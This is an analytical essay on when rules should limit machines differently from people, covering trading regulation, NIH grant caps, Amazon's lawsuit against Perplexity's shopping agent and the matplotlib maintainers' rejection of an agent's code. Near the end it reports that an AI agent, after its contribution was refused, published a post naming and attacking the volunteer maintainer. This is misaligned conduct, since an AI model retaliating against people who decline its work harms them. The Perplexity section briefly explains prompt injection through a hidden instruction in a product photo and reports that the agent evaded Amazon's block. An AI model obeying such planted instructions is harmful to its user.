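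Their other argument concerns programs whose reasons nobody can put into words. A neural network that recognizes dogs may rely on a complicated combination of pixel colors that matches no human concept. Another program can produce a simpler, readable approximation, but nobody may be able to check whether it reflects what the network did. For such a network, an explanation of its design may be the only one anyone can honestly give.

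The Boeing argument is convincing for accident investigators, who need to know about the sensor to prevent the next crash, but it doesn't show that every refused borrower needs the same information. The dog example has the opposite problem, because a list of network weights wouldn't help a borrower. If a lender can't give an applicant an accurate reason they can understand, perhaps it shouldn't use that network for loans. The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems, since Zerilli and colleagues mainly discuss what the affected person should hear, and Günther and Kasirzadeh mainly discuss what a designer should be able to show.

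Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives Zerilli and colleagues a different reply. Hill argues that people tolerate human opacity because hidden human processes are familiar, vary little from person to person, change slowly and rarely lead to bizarre decisions. AI systems differ from each other, change quickly and may fail in new ways, including new forms of discrimination. Hill adds that we shouldn't trust a new kind of human with these traits to make decisions either. On this view there is no double standard, because the same test of stability, uniformity and safety applies to humans and machines.

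Hill's reply is the strongest argument for holding machines to a higher standard, but it depends on facts that can change. Human judgment is also less uniform than Hill suggests, as the large differences between bail judges show. Software is easier to test for hidden patterns than a loan officer. A well-tested program that its developers rarely change could become more predictable than the people it replaced.

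Other writers avoid the comparison by asking what the explanation is for. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) bases the demand for explanation on the affected person's autonomy, which an opaque procedure can threaten whether a person or a computer carries it out. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this matters more than showing its inner workings. A bank could apply either standard to both its staff and its software.

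Some opacity is deliberate, though. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that organizations routinely excuse it by citing trade secrets or the fear that applicants will game the system. A company can choose to disclose how its software works, while a loan officer can't disclose how their own brain works. This is a good reason to demand more from the company, even if the software is no harder to understand than the officer.

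### What people expect of machines

Some limits on machines may exist because people dislike being judged or driven by them. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines algorithm aversion as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. Early experiments had mixed results. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, a 2015 paper found that people were less forgiving of errors by AI than of errors by humans, while a 2019 paper found that people preferred advice from AI.

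Two analyses that combine many experiments have since found a small and shrinking aversion to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analyzed 440 measured effects from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 44 percent of the time. The aversion was stronger in transportation and public safety, weaker in more realistic studies, and close to zero in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found a similar pattern in 287 effects from more than 119,000 people. The two analyses cover much the same research, so they probably share many studies and only partly confirm each other.

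AI agents could reverse the trend. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who see AI as an agent rather than a tool expect it to be more trustworthy and feel more betrayed when it fails.

The kind of task matters too. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes an analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people preferred AI only if they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment. They were happy to let it forecast a product's sales but reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer, even though it has proved at least as good as people at this. Some of this reluctance comes from wanting to be treated as an individual, not from misjudging the AI's accuracy.

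People seem to overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. The British Psychological Society reports that one team of experimenters concluded that we "delude ourselves" about this. The team warned that holding more accurate algorithms to higher standards of transparency might harm society. As the Society points out, somebody first has to show that the algorithm is more accurate.

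In four studies in China and South Korea, Liu, Wang and Vincent found that participants wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Insurance Journal (2018) describes an earlier study by Liu that set the same level as "tolerable" and a hundredfold improvement as "broadly acceptable". The tolerable level means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths, and the broadly acceptable level means 99 percent fewer. If deaths followed the same pattern as Waymo's 85 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes, Waymo would meet the tolerable level but not the broadly acceptable one.

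One explanation for these demands is that most people rate their own driving as above average. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews research suggesting that this is why the claim "safer than the average driver" does not persuade them.

Most drivers could be safer than average. If 90 drivers in 100 have a risk of 50 and the other ten have a risk of 550, the average is 100, and nine drivers in ten are twice as safe as average. A car only 10 percent safer than average would put those drivers at greater risk than their own driving does. It's reasonable for them to want a car at least twice as safe as average, but not a hundred times as safe. Pedestrians are exposed to all drivers, including the ten dangerous ones, so any car safer than average is an improvement for them. The same review cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists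 viewed driverless cars more favorably than drivers did.

A regulator can't take a safety standard straight from a survey. Public distrust is a practical problem, since people won't use cars they fear, but holding safer cars back until everyone feels comfortable leads to more deaths in the meantime.

### Protecting people who already do the work

A limit on machines can also protect the people they compete with. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that prejudice against new technology may play some part in worries about automated decisions, and they mention conveyancing (the legal work of transferring property) and accountancy as professions that stand to lose. They give no evidence that either profession shaped a particular rule.

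Each side in the dispute over drones has a self-interested reason to want the other to carry the extra equipment, but a self-interested party can still be right. For example, a pilot who gains from a rule may also know better than anyone how hard it is to see a drone from the cockpit.

Limits can also protect established machine operators. If meeting a rule costs any company $2 million, that is $2 a customer for a company with a million customers and $200 for one with ten thousand. A large AI company might therefore welcome a demanding rule that keeps smaller rivals out. Examining what a rule does makes more sense than guessing at the motives behind it. A rule that still restricts a machine after the machine has proved safer than people deserves suspicion, even if everyone who wrote it meant well.

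### A test for separate limits

Together, these arguments suggest four conditions that a tighter limit on machines should meet, though none of the writers above proposes them in this form.

1. The machine differs from a person in some way that affects how much harm it can do. Being a machine isn't enough.
2. Rule-makers can't easily measure the dangerous behavior or missing ability itself. If they can, they should regulate that directly, whoever is responsible for it.
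3. The limit is no tighter than the difference requires, so it blocks as little useful activity as possible.
4. The limit loosens or ends when the difference does.

Wikipedia's approval process for bots is a principled way to single out machines. A bot's speed affects how much harm it can do, and editors can't measure a new bot's error rate until it has made some edits. The process requires only a short trial, and the restriction ends once the operator has shown that the bot works. It is less justified for a program that edits as slowly as a person, because speed is part of the reason for it.

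India's ban on market orders by trading algorithms is not principled. A program's speed does make bad orders more dangerous, but the exchange can measure the danger directly by checking how far each order would move the price. The ban also blocks small, harmless orders in heavily traded stocks and makes no exception for an algorithm with a perfect record. A person can still send a market order in a thinly traded stock and get the same absurd price an algorithm would. A price collar on every order would protect both.

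## Limiting conduct or limiting a kind of actor

A rule that singles out automated accounts uses automation as a proxy for harmful behavior, because automation is easier to observe. The proxy will be wrong about some accounts. A limit on behavior also makes mistakes, so a rule-maker has to compare how many harmful accounts each limit would catch and how many harmless ones it would burden.

Suppose a website has 1,000 accounts. Programs run 200 of them, and 20 of those are harmful. People run the other 800, and 8 of those are harmful. The site could limit every automated account, or it could limit every account that acts above a certain speed, whoever runs it. For the table, suppose that 82 accounts exceed that speed and that 22 of those are harmful.

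| | Limit on automated accounts | Limit on fast accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts limited | 200 | 82 |
| Harmful accounts caught, out of 28 | 20 | 22 |
| Harmless accounts burdened | 180 | 60 |
| Harmless accounts burdened for each harmful one caught | 9 | 2.7 |

The speed threshold catches more harmful accounts than a limit on automated accounts would, and it restricts fewer harmless ones. Automated accounts are ten times as likely to be harmful as human ones, but nine in ten automated accounts are harmless, and limiting only those accounts would miss all eight harmful human accounts.

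A few changes to the example, such as accounting for timing, would reverse the result. The site can require approval before a program starts, but it can't measure an account's speed until the account has begun to act. If a third of the damage happens before the speed threshold takes effect, catching 22 accounts prevents only as much harm as stopping about 15 at the start. The limit on automation then stops the equivalent of five more harmful accounts but burdens 120 more harmless ones. That trade would be worth making to prevent a $460 million trading loss, but not to prevent a few misspelled words.

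The two limits may also burden people differently. If registering a program takes an hour and each harmless account loses ten hours of work to a speed cap, the limit on automation takes up 180 hours of people's time in total and the speed cap takes up 600.

Harmful accounts can also adapt. If seven of the 22 slow down to just below the threshold, the cap catches only 15. This is partly a success when their speed makes them dangerous, but a program can also do harm by posting one convincing lie a day. Programs can evade a limit on automation too, by posing as people. If seven of the 20 harmful ones do so, that limit catches only 13.

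Counting accounts also treats every harmful account as equally damaging. Suppose the fast harmful accounts are 16 programs and six people, and each harmful program does ten units of damage while each harmful person does one. The limit on automation then stops 200 of the 208 units of damage, and the speed threshold stops 166.

### Why the US futures regulator withdrew its rules for automated traders

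In December 2015 the CFTC unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Reg AT). It would have required pre-trade controls at certain automated trading firms, at the brokers that handle customers' futures trades, and at the exchanges. Some automated firms would have had to register with the CFTC even if they held no customers' money, and to hand over their source code without a subpoena.

The trading industry objected strongly. In November 2016 the CFTC proposed a revised version with controls at two levels instead of three, but commenters still called it too prescriptive and said the benefits didn't justify the costs. In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw both versions. The statements attached to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) give each side's reasons.

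Heath Tarbert, the chairman, objected that Reg AT assumed automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading. He pointed out that people who mistype orders also disrupt electronic markets, as do programs that flood an exchange with messages. Reg AT's list of controls also dated from 2015, and futures volumes had since grown by more than 50 percent. Tarbert thought exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did and needed freedom to update their controls.

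Brian Quintenz, another member of the majority, objected to making firms register "based purely on their trading functionality, strategies or market access methods". Quintenz also thought the demand for source code was probably unconstitutional, and argued that exchanges and firms already had good reasons to prevent malfunctions.

At the same meeting, the commissioners voted 4–1 to propose three principles for all electronic trading, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), a report by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Exchanges would have to set rules for their participants to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, have risk controls of their own, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The controls would cover every electronic order, whether a person or a program sent it.

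Rostin Behnam voted against both the withdrawal and the principles. He noted that the new principles were three sentences long and left their key terms undefined, and that the CFTC itself believed exchanges were already dealing with most of the risks. The proposal therefore seemed to require nothing new, but it was vague enough that the CFTC could later punish an exchange for breaking a rule nobody could have foreseen.

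Behnam also cited a surge in September and October 2019, when the data generated by trading in Eurodollar futures (contracts on short-term dollar interest rates) reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange responded by increasing its penalties for excessive messages and disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam thought that requiring pre-trade controls, including message limits, could have prevented the surge.

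Dan Berkovitz voted for the principles but against withdrawing Reg AT. He doubted that their general wording would be effective, since the CFTC already had a general rule requiring exchanges to control the risk of disruption. He also argued that controls were needed at several stages of an order, including at the firm that creates it. This is a good argument because a firm with a faulty program may send a tolerable number of orders to each of five exchanges and still take on far more risk than it can bear, and no single exchange would see the total.

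Both sides treated whom a rule covers and how detailed it is as a single choice, but a regulator can decide them separately. Tarbert's point about mistyped orders supports covering everyone, but it doesn't show that the rule has to be written in general terms. Behnam's example supports a detailed rule, but a message limit doesn't need a definition of an automated trader, because no one entering orders by hand could reach it. The CFTC could have required every firm and exchange to block orders above a set size and to cap messages, while letting each choose and revise its own figures. This would have answered most of the majority's objections to Reg AT and most of the dissenters' objections to the principles.

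### A typing error and an algorithm

A much larger example of Tarbert's point about typing errors came two years later. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times as much. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, describes what went wrong.

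The firm's order system displayed 711 alerts in a pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were for hard blocks. The rest were for soft blocks, which a trader could override without scrolling down to read the alerts, and the trader did so.

The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes during the selling.

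People whose job was to watch for such errors didn't stop it. One team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team, covering for colleagues on leave, failed to react to 284 alerts, each about an order worth more than $25 million.

The case is hard to classify because a person made the mistake and a program carried it out. The algorithm appears to have worked as intended, so a rule aimed only at malfunctioning programs would not have applied. Automation still contributed to the harm, because a human broker who received an order to sell $189 billion of shares would almost certainly have called back to check. But the algorithm also limited the damage by selling gradually. It had sold less than one percent of the order when the trader cancelled the rest.

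The Prudential Regulation Authority avoided the classification problem by applying both kinds of rule. It found that Citigroup had broken two rules on algorithmic trading and three general ones, which require firms to act with skill and care, manage their risks and control their affairs effectively. It also expects any system that can send instructions to a trading algorithm to block people's typing errors. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. The case was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority.

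A hard block on the total value of a basket would have been enough. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had one, but the London desk didn't. Such a block restricts conduct, because it works the same way whether a person mistypes a figure or a program miscalculates it.

EU law still doesn't require firms to apply the detailed controls for algorithmic trading to their manual trades, although ESMA calls doing so a best practice. The Citigroup case makes this distinction hard to defend. It would be more consistent to divide the controls by the fault they prevent. Both people and programs can enter an absurd price or size, so price collars and maximum order values should cover every order. A throttle on repeated executions is useful mainly for programs, since a person would probably notice they were repeating the same trade a hundred times.

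A size cap that covers everyone can also cause trouble when people work around it, as happened at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The two orders would have offset each other, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of 20 million euros for a single order. Staff saw that the purchase had failed, split it in two and sent the first part, for two million shares, just in time for the closing auction. They didn't notice until after the auction that the sale had failed too. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

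### Labeling by kind and limiting by conduct

A rule-maker can also identify machines without restricting them much, and reserve heavier duties for those that act fast. India's rules for retail investors work roughly this way. When a customer's own software sends orders to a broker through an API, NSE counts every order as algorithmic, and each must carry a tag identifying it as such, even if the customer stays within a threshold of ten orders a second. An algorithm apparently needs to be registered with the exchange only if it exceeds that threshold.

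In the website example, all 200 automated accounts would have to carry the tag, which is a small burden on each, while only the fast ones would have to register. Tagging also lets an exchange compare how often tagged and untagged orders go wrong, and so find out whether automation is a good proxy at all.

A program could send ten orders a second, or 600 a minute, without crossing the threshold. If a fault lost $100 on each order, the program would lose $60,000 a minute. The threshold is therefore better at separating ordinary customers from professional-style traders than at separating safe programs from dangerous ones. A customer with a faulty program still depends on the broker's risk controls.

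In India, a company that sells a "black box" trading algorithm, whose logic users can't see, must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on it. Most retail algorithms must also run on the broker's servers so that the broker keeps control of the orders, but customers who write their own may run them elsewhere from a fixed internet address.

Labeling also takes time to implement. India's securities regulator had planned to start the system in August 2025 but postponed it twice. SEBI (2025) explains that most brokers needed more time to change their systems, and sets 1 April 2026 as the date the rules would bind all brokers.

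Wikipedia relies more on judgment than on thresholds. In its bot policy, the rule on bot-like editing applies to bad edits made fast or in bulk, whoever makes them, so an editor accused of secretly running a bot can't defend such edits by proving they were typed by hand. Editors therefore don't have to determine whether a person or a bot made the edits. They often couldn't, because a page's history records the account name and time of an edit but not how it was made.

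Speed alone doesn't break the rule, so someone who fixes 40 broken links in ten minutes is following it if the fixes are right. In the website example, the rule wouldn't affect the 60 harmless fast accounts that a fixed speed cap would burden. The drawback is that the rule has no effect until someone finds the errors. Wikipedia addresses this by requiring approval for bots before their first edit.

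The policy's rule on creating articles and other pages that readers see depends on both the kind of actor and the scale of the activity. Editors need approval before using automated or semi-automated tools to create these pages on a large scale. Wikipedians never agreed on what "large-scale" means, though nobody opposed a suggestion of more than 25 or 50 pages. A vague threshold is harder to follow than India's threshold of ten orders a second, but it is also harder to evade by creating 24 pages at a time to stay under the limit.

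### What an equal cap costs

A limit that covers everyone also restricts people who never caused the problem. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set such a limit after some researchers began submitting large numbers of grant applications. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 in a single round. Since September 2025, the agency has accepted at most six applications a year from any one lead researcher, not counting those for training and conference grants. Renewals and resubmissions count toward the six.

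Under a cap of six applications a year, a scientist who runs a large laboratory and writes eight careful applications without AI has to drop two. The agency expected this to be rare, because few researchers had been averaging more than six. This is the right thing to check before imposing the same cap on everyone, because a limit that hardly any legitimate user comes near does little harm and removes the need to work out who used a machine.

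The agency also tried to identify machine-written work. It refuses applications that AI has "substantially developed", in whole or in any section, and threatens sanctions if it detects AI after making an award. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* includes a statement for researchers to certify that their application complies. A scientist who had AI rewrite every paragraph might sign it in good faith, since "substantially" is open to interpretation. The cap of six is much easier to enforce than the ban because it only requires counting applications.

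The cap hasn't kept the number of applications down. A year later, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reported a record 33,640 applications for one of its three yearly funding rounds, and more than 35,000 under review for a later one, with some deadlines still to come. Most review panels now discuss only 30 to 35 percent of their applications, down from the usual rate of about half. NIH first made this change after a 2025 government shutdown caused it to miss many review meetings, but has kept it because of the number of applications. NIH doesn't say how much of the increase is due to AI.

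A cap can limit individuals and still fail to limit the total. Suppose 200 researchers send 15 applications a year each, and 19,800 others send an average of 1.5, for a total of 32,700. A cap of six removes 1,800 of these. If AI then makes writing easier and the others raise their average to two, they add 9,900. The total ends up about a quarter higher than before the cap, and nobody has broken the rule. A lower cap would control the total better, but it would restrict far more people who write their own applications. The record shows that limiting the heaviest users doesn't help much when the growth comes from everyone else. It doesn't show that the cap was useless, because the numbers might have been higher without it.

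### How much human involvement takes an actor outside the rule

Most automated work involves people at some point, so a limit that applies only to automated agents must specify how much a person has to do before the work no longer counts as automated.

ESMA interprets EU trading law strictly and considers a trade algorithmic if a program determines any part of the order, even if a trader has to approve each order before it goes out. The table applies ESMA's guidance to some common arrangements.

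| What the software does | Algorithmic trading? |
| --- | --- |
| Alerts a trader to an opportunity, and the trader enters and manages the order by hand | No |
| Chooses a price, and the trader approves the order | Yes |
| Splits a large order into smaller ones | Yes |
| Sends a finished order to an exchange without changing anything else about it | No |
| Moves the unfilled part of an order between exchanges as prices change | Yes |

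Other laws use nearly the opposite test. Article 22 of the GDPR, for instance, applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If a bank employee approved one program's share trades and another program's loan refusals with equal care, the trades would count as algorithmic, but the refusals might not count as automated decisions.

The tests give companies different incentives to involve people. If human approval takes an activity outside the rule, a company may be tempted to add cursory approval. Someone who spends ten seconds on each decision can approve 1,000 of them in under three hours. A regulator then has to judge whether the involvement was meaningful, which usually means finding out what the employee looked at and how often they disagreed. Under ESMA's test, human approval doesn't exempt a firm, even if it pays a skilled trader to examine every order.

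The stricter test suits trading, because a person glancing at each order does little to stop a fast-moving fault, and the required controls are useful whether or not anyone is watching. For loans, part of the law's purpose is to let applicants be heard by a person, so it makes sense for the rules to depend on whether that happened. Even then, safeguards against inaccurate scores should still apply when an employee merely clicks to approve a decision.

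New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how a company can use the definition of a tool to avoid a rule. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use such tools to commission an independent audit for bias by sex and race, and to publish a summary. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Researchers who searched employers' websites in the first months found few published audits. Many employers may have ignored the law, or they may have decided their tools didn't count. Outsiders can't tell which, because an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to say so, and they can't see how much weight a manager gave to a score.

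A definition can also leave out dangerous machines. Martins Pereira's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), generally praises the EU's rules but criticizes their exclusion of simple order routers, programs that choose which exchange an order goes to and change nothing else about the order. The EU apparently thought these routers were less risky, but Martins Pereira argues that a simple program can also malfunction, repeat itself at high speed and overload an exchange, and cites Knight Capital's router as an example. The CFTC had used the same example when defending Reg AT, which would have covered simple routers.

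Knight's router is a weaker example than it looks, because it also split orders into smaller ones. ESMA's 2026 guidance counts that as algorithmic trading, so the EU's rules would probably cover the same router today. The general objection still holds, because a router that only forwards orders could get stuck and forward the same one 10,000 times. The effect on the exchange would be the same however little the router was supposed to decide.

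Firms also find the categories hard to apply. EU law distinguishes programs that decide what to buy from programs that carry out the decision, and divides both groups further, but real trading systems often combine several types. Martins Pereira reports that Britain's FCA has advised firms to apply the same controls even to some programs that may fall outside the definition. Cautious firms may therefore pay for controls they don't need or avoid harmless software that would have helped their traders.

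The exemption for trading without algorithms may matter less each year, since ESMA now regards professional trading without them as an exception. As the share of firms using algorithms rises, regulators learn less about a firm from the fact that it uses them. If 95 firms in 100 do, a rule for algorithmic traders covers almost every firm, and regulators need another way to decide which of the 95 to watch.

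EU law uses speed to define one kind of actor, the high-frequency trader, and puts extra duties on it. Martins Pereira argues for dropping this category too, because it includes both market makers, who make trading cheaper for others, and firms whose strategies may do harm. A firm that trades only with its own money is usually exempt from most of MiFID II, but if it does high-frequency trading, it must follow the whole law, including rules on how much capital it must hold. Those rules could discourage useful market making, and they have little to do with the danger of a runaway program.

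Martins Pereira would instead apply only the rules that address algorithmic risks to every firm that trades its own money with direct access to an exchange. This criterion depends on a firm's position in the system rather than on its conduct or the kind of actor it is. It would cover some slow and careful firms that pose little risk, but nobody would have to measure a firm's speed, classify its software or ask how closely its traders read the screen, because the exchange already knows which firms are connected to it.

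## Whether an AI agent has its user's permissions

A shopping website can't easily apply a rule for automated actors to an AI agent that works inside its user's own account, because the orders come from a customer the site already knows. Companies that make agents often argue that no separate rule should apply anyway:

1. The user may do something on the site, such as buy a kettle.
2. The user may use tools to do it.
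3. An AI agent is such a tool.
4. So the agent may do it for the user.

The inheritance argument is that an AI agent has its user's permissions. Perplexity, an AI company, made this argument in the statement *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), which claims that the agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, visits websites with the user's credentials, permissions and rights.

The argument that an agent has its user's permissions works only if the user is allowed to use any tool, and few sites guarantee that. Similarly, a fishing licence may cover a rod but not a half-mile net.

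### A browser, an assistant, a script and an agent

The argument that software inherits its user's permissions clearly works for an ordinary browser. Nobody can visit a website without some program to fetch and display it, so permission to visit has to include permission to use one. The person using the browser still chooses what to buy and clicks the button to order it.

A human assistant isn't a tool, but often has the permissions of the person they work for, because the law lets people act through others. A shop will usually serve an executive's assistant without asking questions. But a gym member can't lend the membership to a friend, so whether a permission passes to a helper depends on what the permission was for.

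A script is a tool that takes only the steps its author wrote, but it can turn a permitted activity into a different one. A customer can look up the price of a kettle on a shop's site, but a script that looks it up every second makes 86,400 requests a day, which the site's owner probably never meant to allow. In 2016 the US Congress banned software that gets around limits on ticket purchases, even though each buyer was free to buy a ticket.

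An agent can work at the scale of a script, and it also has some of the discretion of an assistant. If a user asks for the cheapest kettle, the agent might open a store credit account to get a discount, which the user is allowed to do but never asked for.

Someone other than the user may also be able to redirect the agent. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical analysis, explains that a language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream and doesn't reliably distinguish them. In an attack called prompt injection, a seller could hide an instruction in a product photo telling the model to choose that seller's kettle. An ordinary browser would only display the photo.

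An agent's permissions are therefore better described as an overlap, written ∩:

**what the agent may do = what the user may do ∩ what the user has delegated ∩ what the site allows through an agent**

People who argue that an agent inherits its user's permissions are right that those permissions set an upper limit on what the agent may do. But the permissions don't show that the user delegated a particular step, or that the site has to accept an agent.

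### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025), writing as Amazon's lawyer, says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Kaba adds that this risked making returns difficult, and that Perplexity agreed to stop. Perplexity can't use the inheritance argument to defend this earlier arrangement, because the orders didn't go through the customers' own accounts.

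Comet, which Perplexity released in 2025, uses the customer's account. When someone asks it to find a product, the agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the customer's computer, not Perplexity's servers, then sends the request to Amazon.

According to Kaba, Amazon noticed the agent in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours a new version of Comet got around the block. Amazon sued that November.

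One of Amazon's complaints is that an attacker who takes control of the agent could act inside a customer's account. Educated Guesswork accepts that prompt injection is a problem without a complete defence, but points out that all browsers have security flaws and doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit. Amazon's security evidence in court was also thin, because only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and it was a site other than Amazon.

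Amazon also says Comet makes shopping worse. Kaba writes that the agent may not pick the best price or delivery method, and doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. But customers who choose Comet presumably prefer it, and they can stop using it. Amazon has its own reasons to prefer its usual pages, which show products that sellers have paid to promote and that an agent can ignore. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also cited the cost of filtering out AI-generated views before charging advertisers.

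Amazon's better argument is that a store should be able to decide how others do business in it. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app brings its own customers to the restaurant, while Comet's users already have Amazon accounts. Amazon also told an appeals court that website owners can best guard against agents' unintended actions (MLex, 2026).

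Perplexity compares Comet to Apple's browser Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout, and argues that the agent has no intentions apart from the user's. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that critics fear rules for outside agents will protect Amazon from rivals.

### What the courts decided

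Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. It relied on a 2016 case in which a company called Power Ventures kept acting through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power Ventures liable even though the users had agreed.

In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge considered the agent's access unauthorized by Amazon, even if the customer had permitted it. The judge thus rejected, at least at that stage, the argument that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

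The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). Smith reasoned that the law punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the agent is "a tool, not a person". In Smith's view, the customer accessed Amazon with the agent's help, and Perplexity did not access Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers accomplices to a crime. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the result right both legally and technically.

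The ruling gives the inheritance argument only limited support. The court accepted that the agent is a tool under the hacking law and its Californian counterpart. But because it found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, it did not have to decide whether a customer's permission would have been enough. A footnote leaves Amazon free to control access through the terms its customers agree to. Smith also left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, and whether different facts could show that Perplexity controlled the agent closely enough to have itself accessed Amazon's computers.

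Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin reports that in the complaint Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. This accusation could matter a good deal if it concerns how Comet works, because the August ruling applies only to the facts then before the court.

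The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was breaching terms the customers had accepted. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords.

Relying on contract shifts some of the risk to customers, because they agreed to the terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, warns that if any site can ban any software in its terms, people may break contracts without realizing it. He also recognizes that sites need to keep hostile visitors out, but thinks they will probably claim more power than they need. A term that requires agents to identify themselves would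 address much of Amazon's security complaint while restricting customers less than a ban would.

### Permission and disguise

Whether an agent has permission is separate from whether it discloses that it is an agent. Amazon accuses Perplexity of trespassing and of disguising its agent, but the evidence for each accusation is different.

The disguise dispute is mostly about the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to each site. Comet sends the same string as Google's browser, Chrome. This is weak evidence of deception, partly because Comet is built on much of the same code as Chrome. Educated Guesswork also points out that such imitation is normal. Chrome's own string mentions Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari, because sites have often withheld features from browsers they didn't recognize.

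Changing the string to get around a block would be much stronger evidence, because by then Perplexity knew what Amazon wanted. Smith notes that the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly did this.

Perplexity argues that an assistant should be indistinguishable from its user, and that companies have no right to discriminate between users based on the AI they choose. The argument has some merit. Blind customers don't have to announce that they use a screen reader, and most people would object if a shop charged them more for using one. But unlike a screen reader, an agent can place orders itself, and if 500 accounts order the wrong size on the same morning, the shop needs to know whether a faulty update to one agent caused it. Asking agents to identify themselves would be easier to justify if sites couldn't use the information just to shut out competitors.

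### The agent that matplotlib turned away

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the same OpenClaw software as TomWikiAssist, submitted a small change to speed up part of Matplotlib's code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because it came from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post in which it named Shambaugh, went through Shambaugh's own contributions and blamed the refusal on prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology.

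The argument that an agent inherits its user's permissions seems to fit matplotlib well, because anyone may propose a change to the project and programmers have always used tools. The maintainers refused this change because they had left the task open so that a newcomer could learn how the project works. They also cited the burden that AI-written code puts on volunteer reviewers when it takes so little effort to produce. Their reasons had little to do with the quality of the change. The project required a person who understood each contribution to take responsibility for it.

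The agent objected in its post that maintainers should judge the code and ignore who wrote it. That is reasonable if submissions serve only to improve the program, and a project does lose something when it turns away good code. But keeping easy tasks for beginners isn't prejudice against machines, because it would exclude an expert human too. The review problem is different, because one good submission from an agent takes no longer to check than one from a person. It becomes a reason to refuse agents only when they send many submissions, or when nobody competent is available to answer questions about the code.

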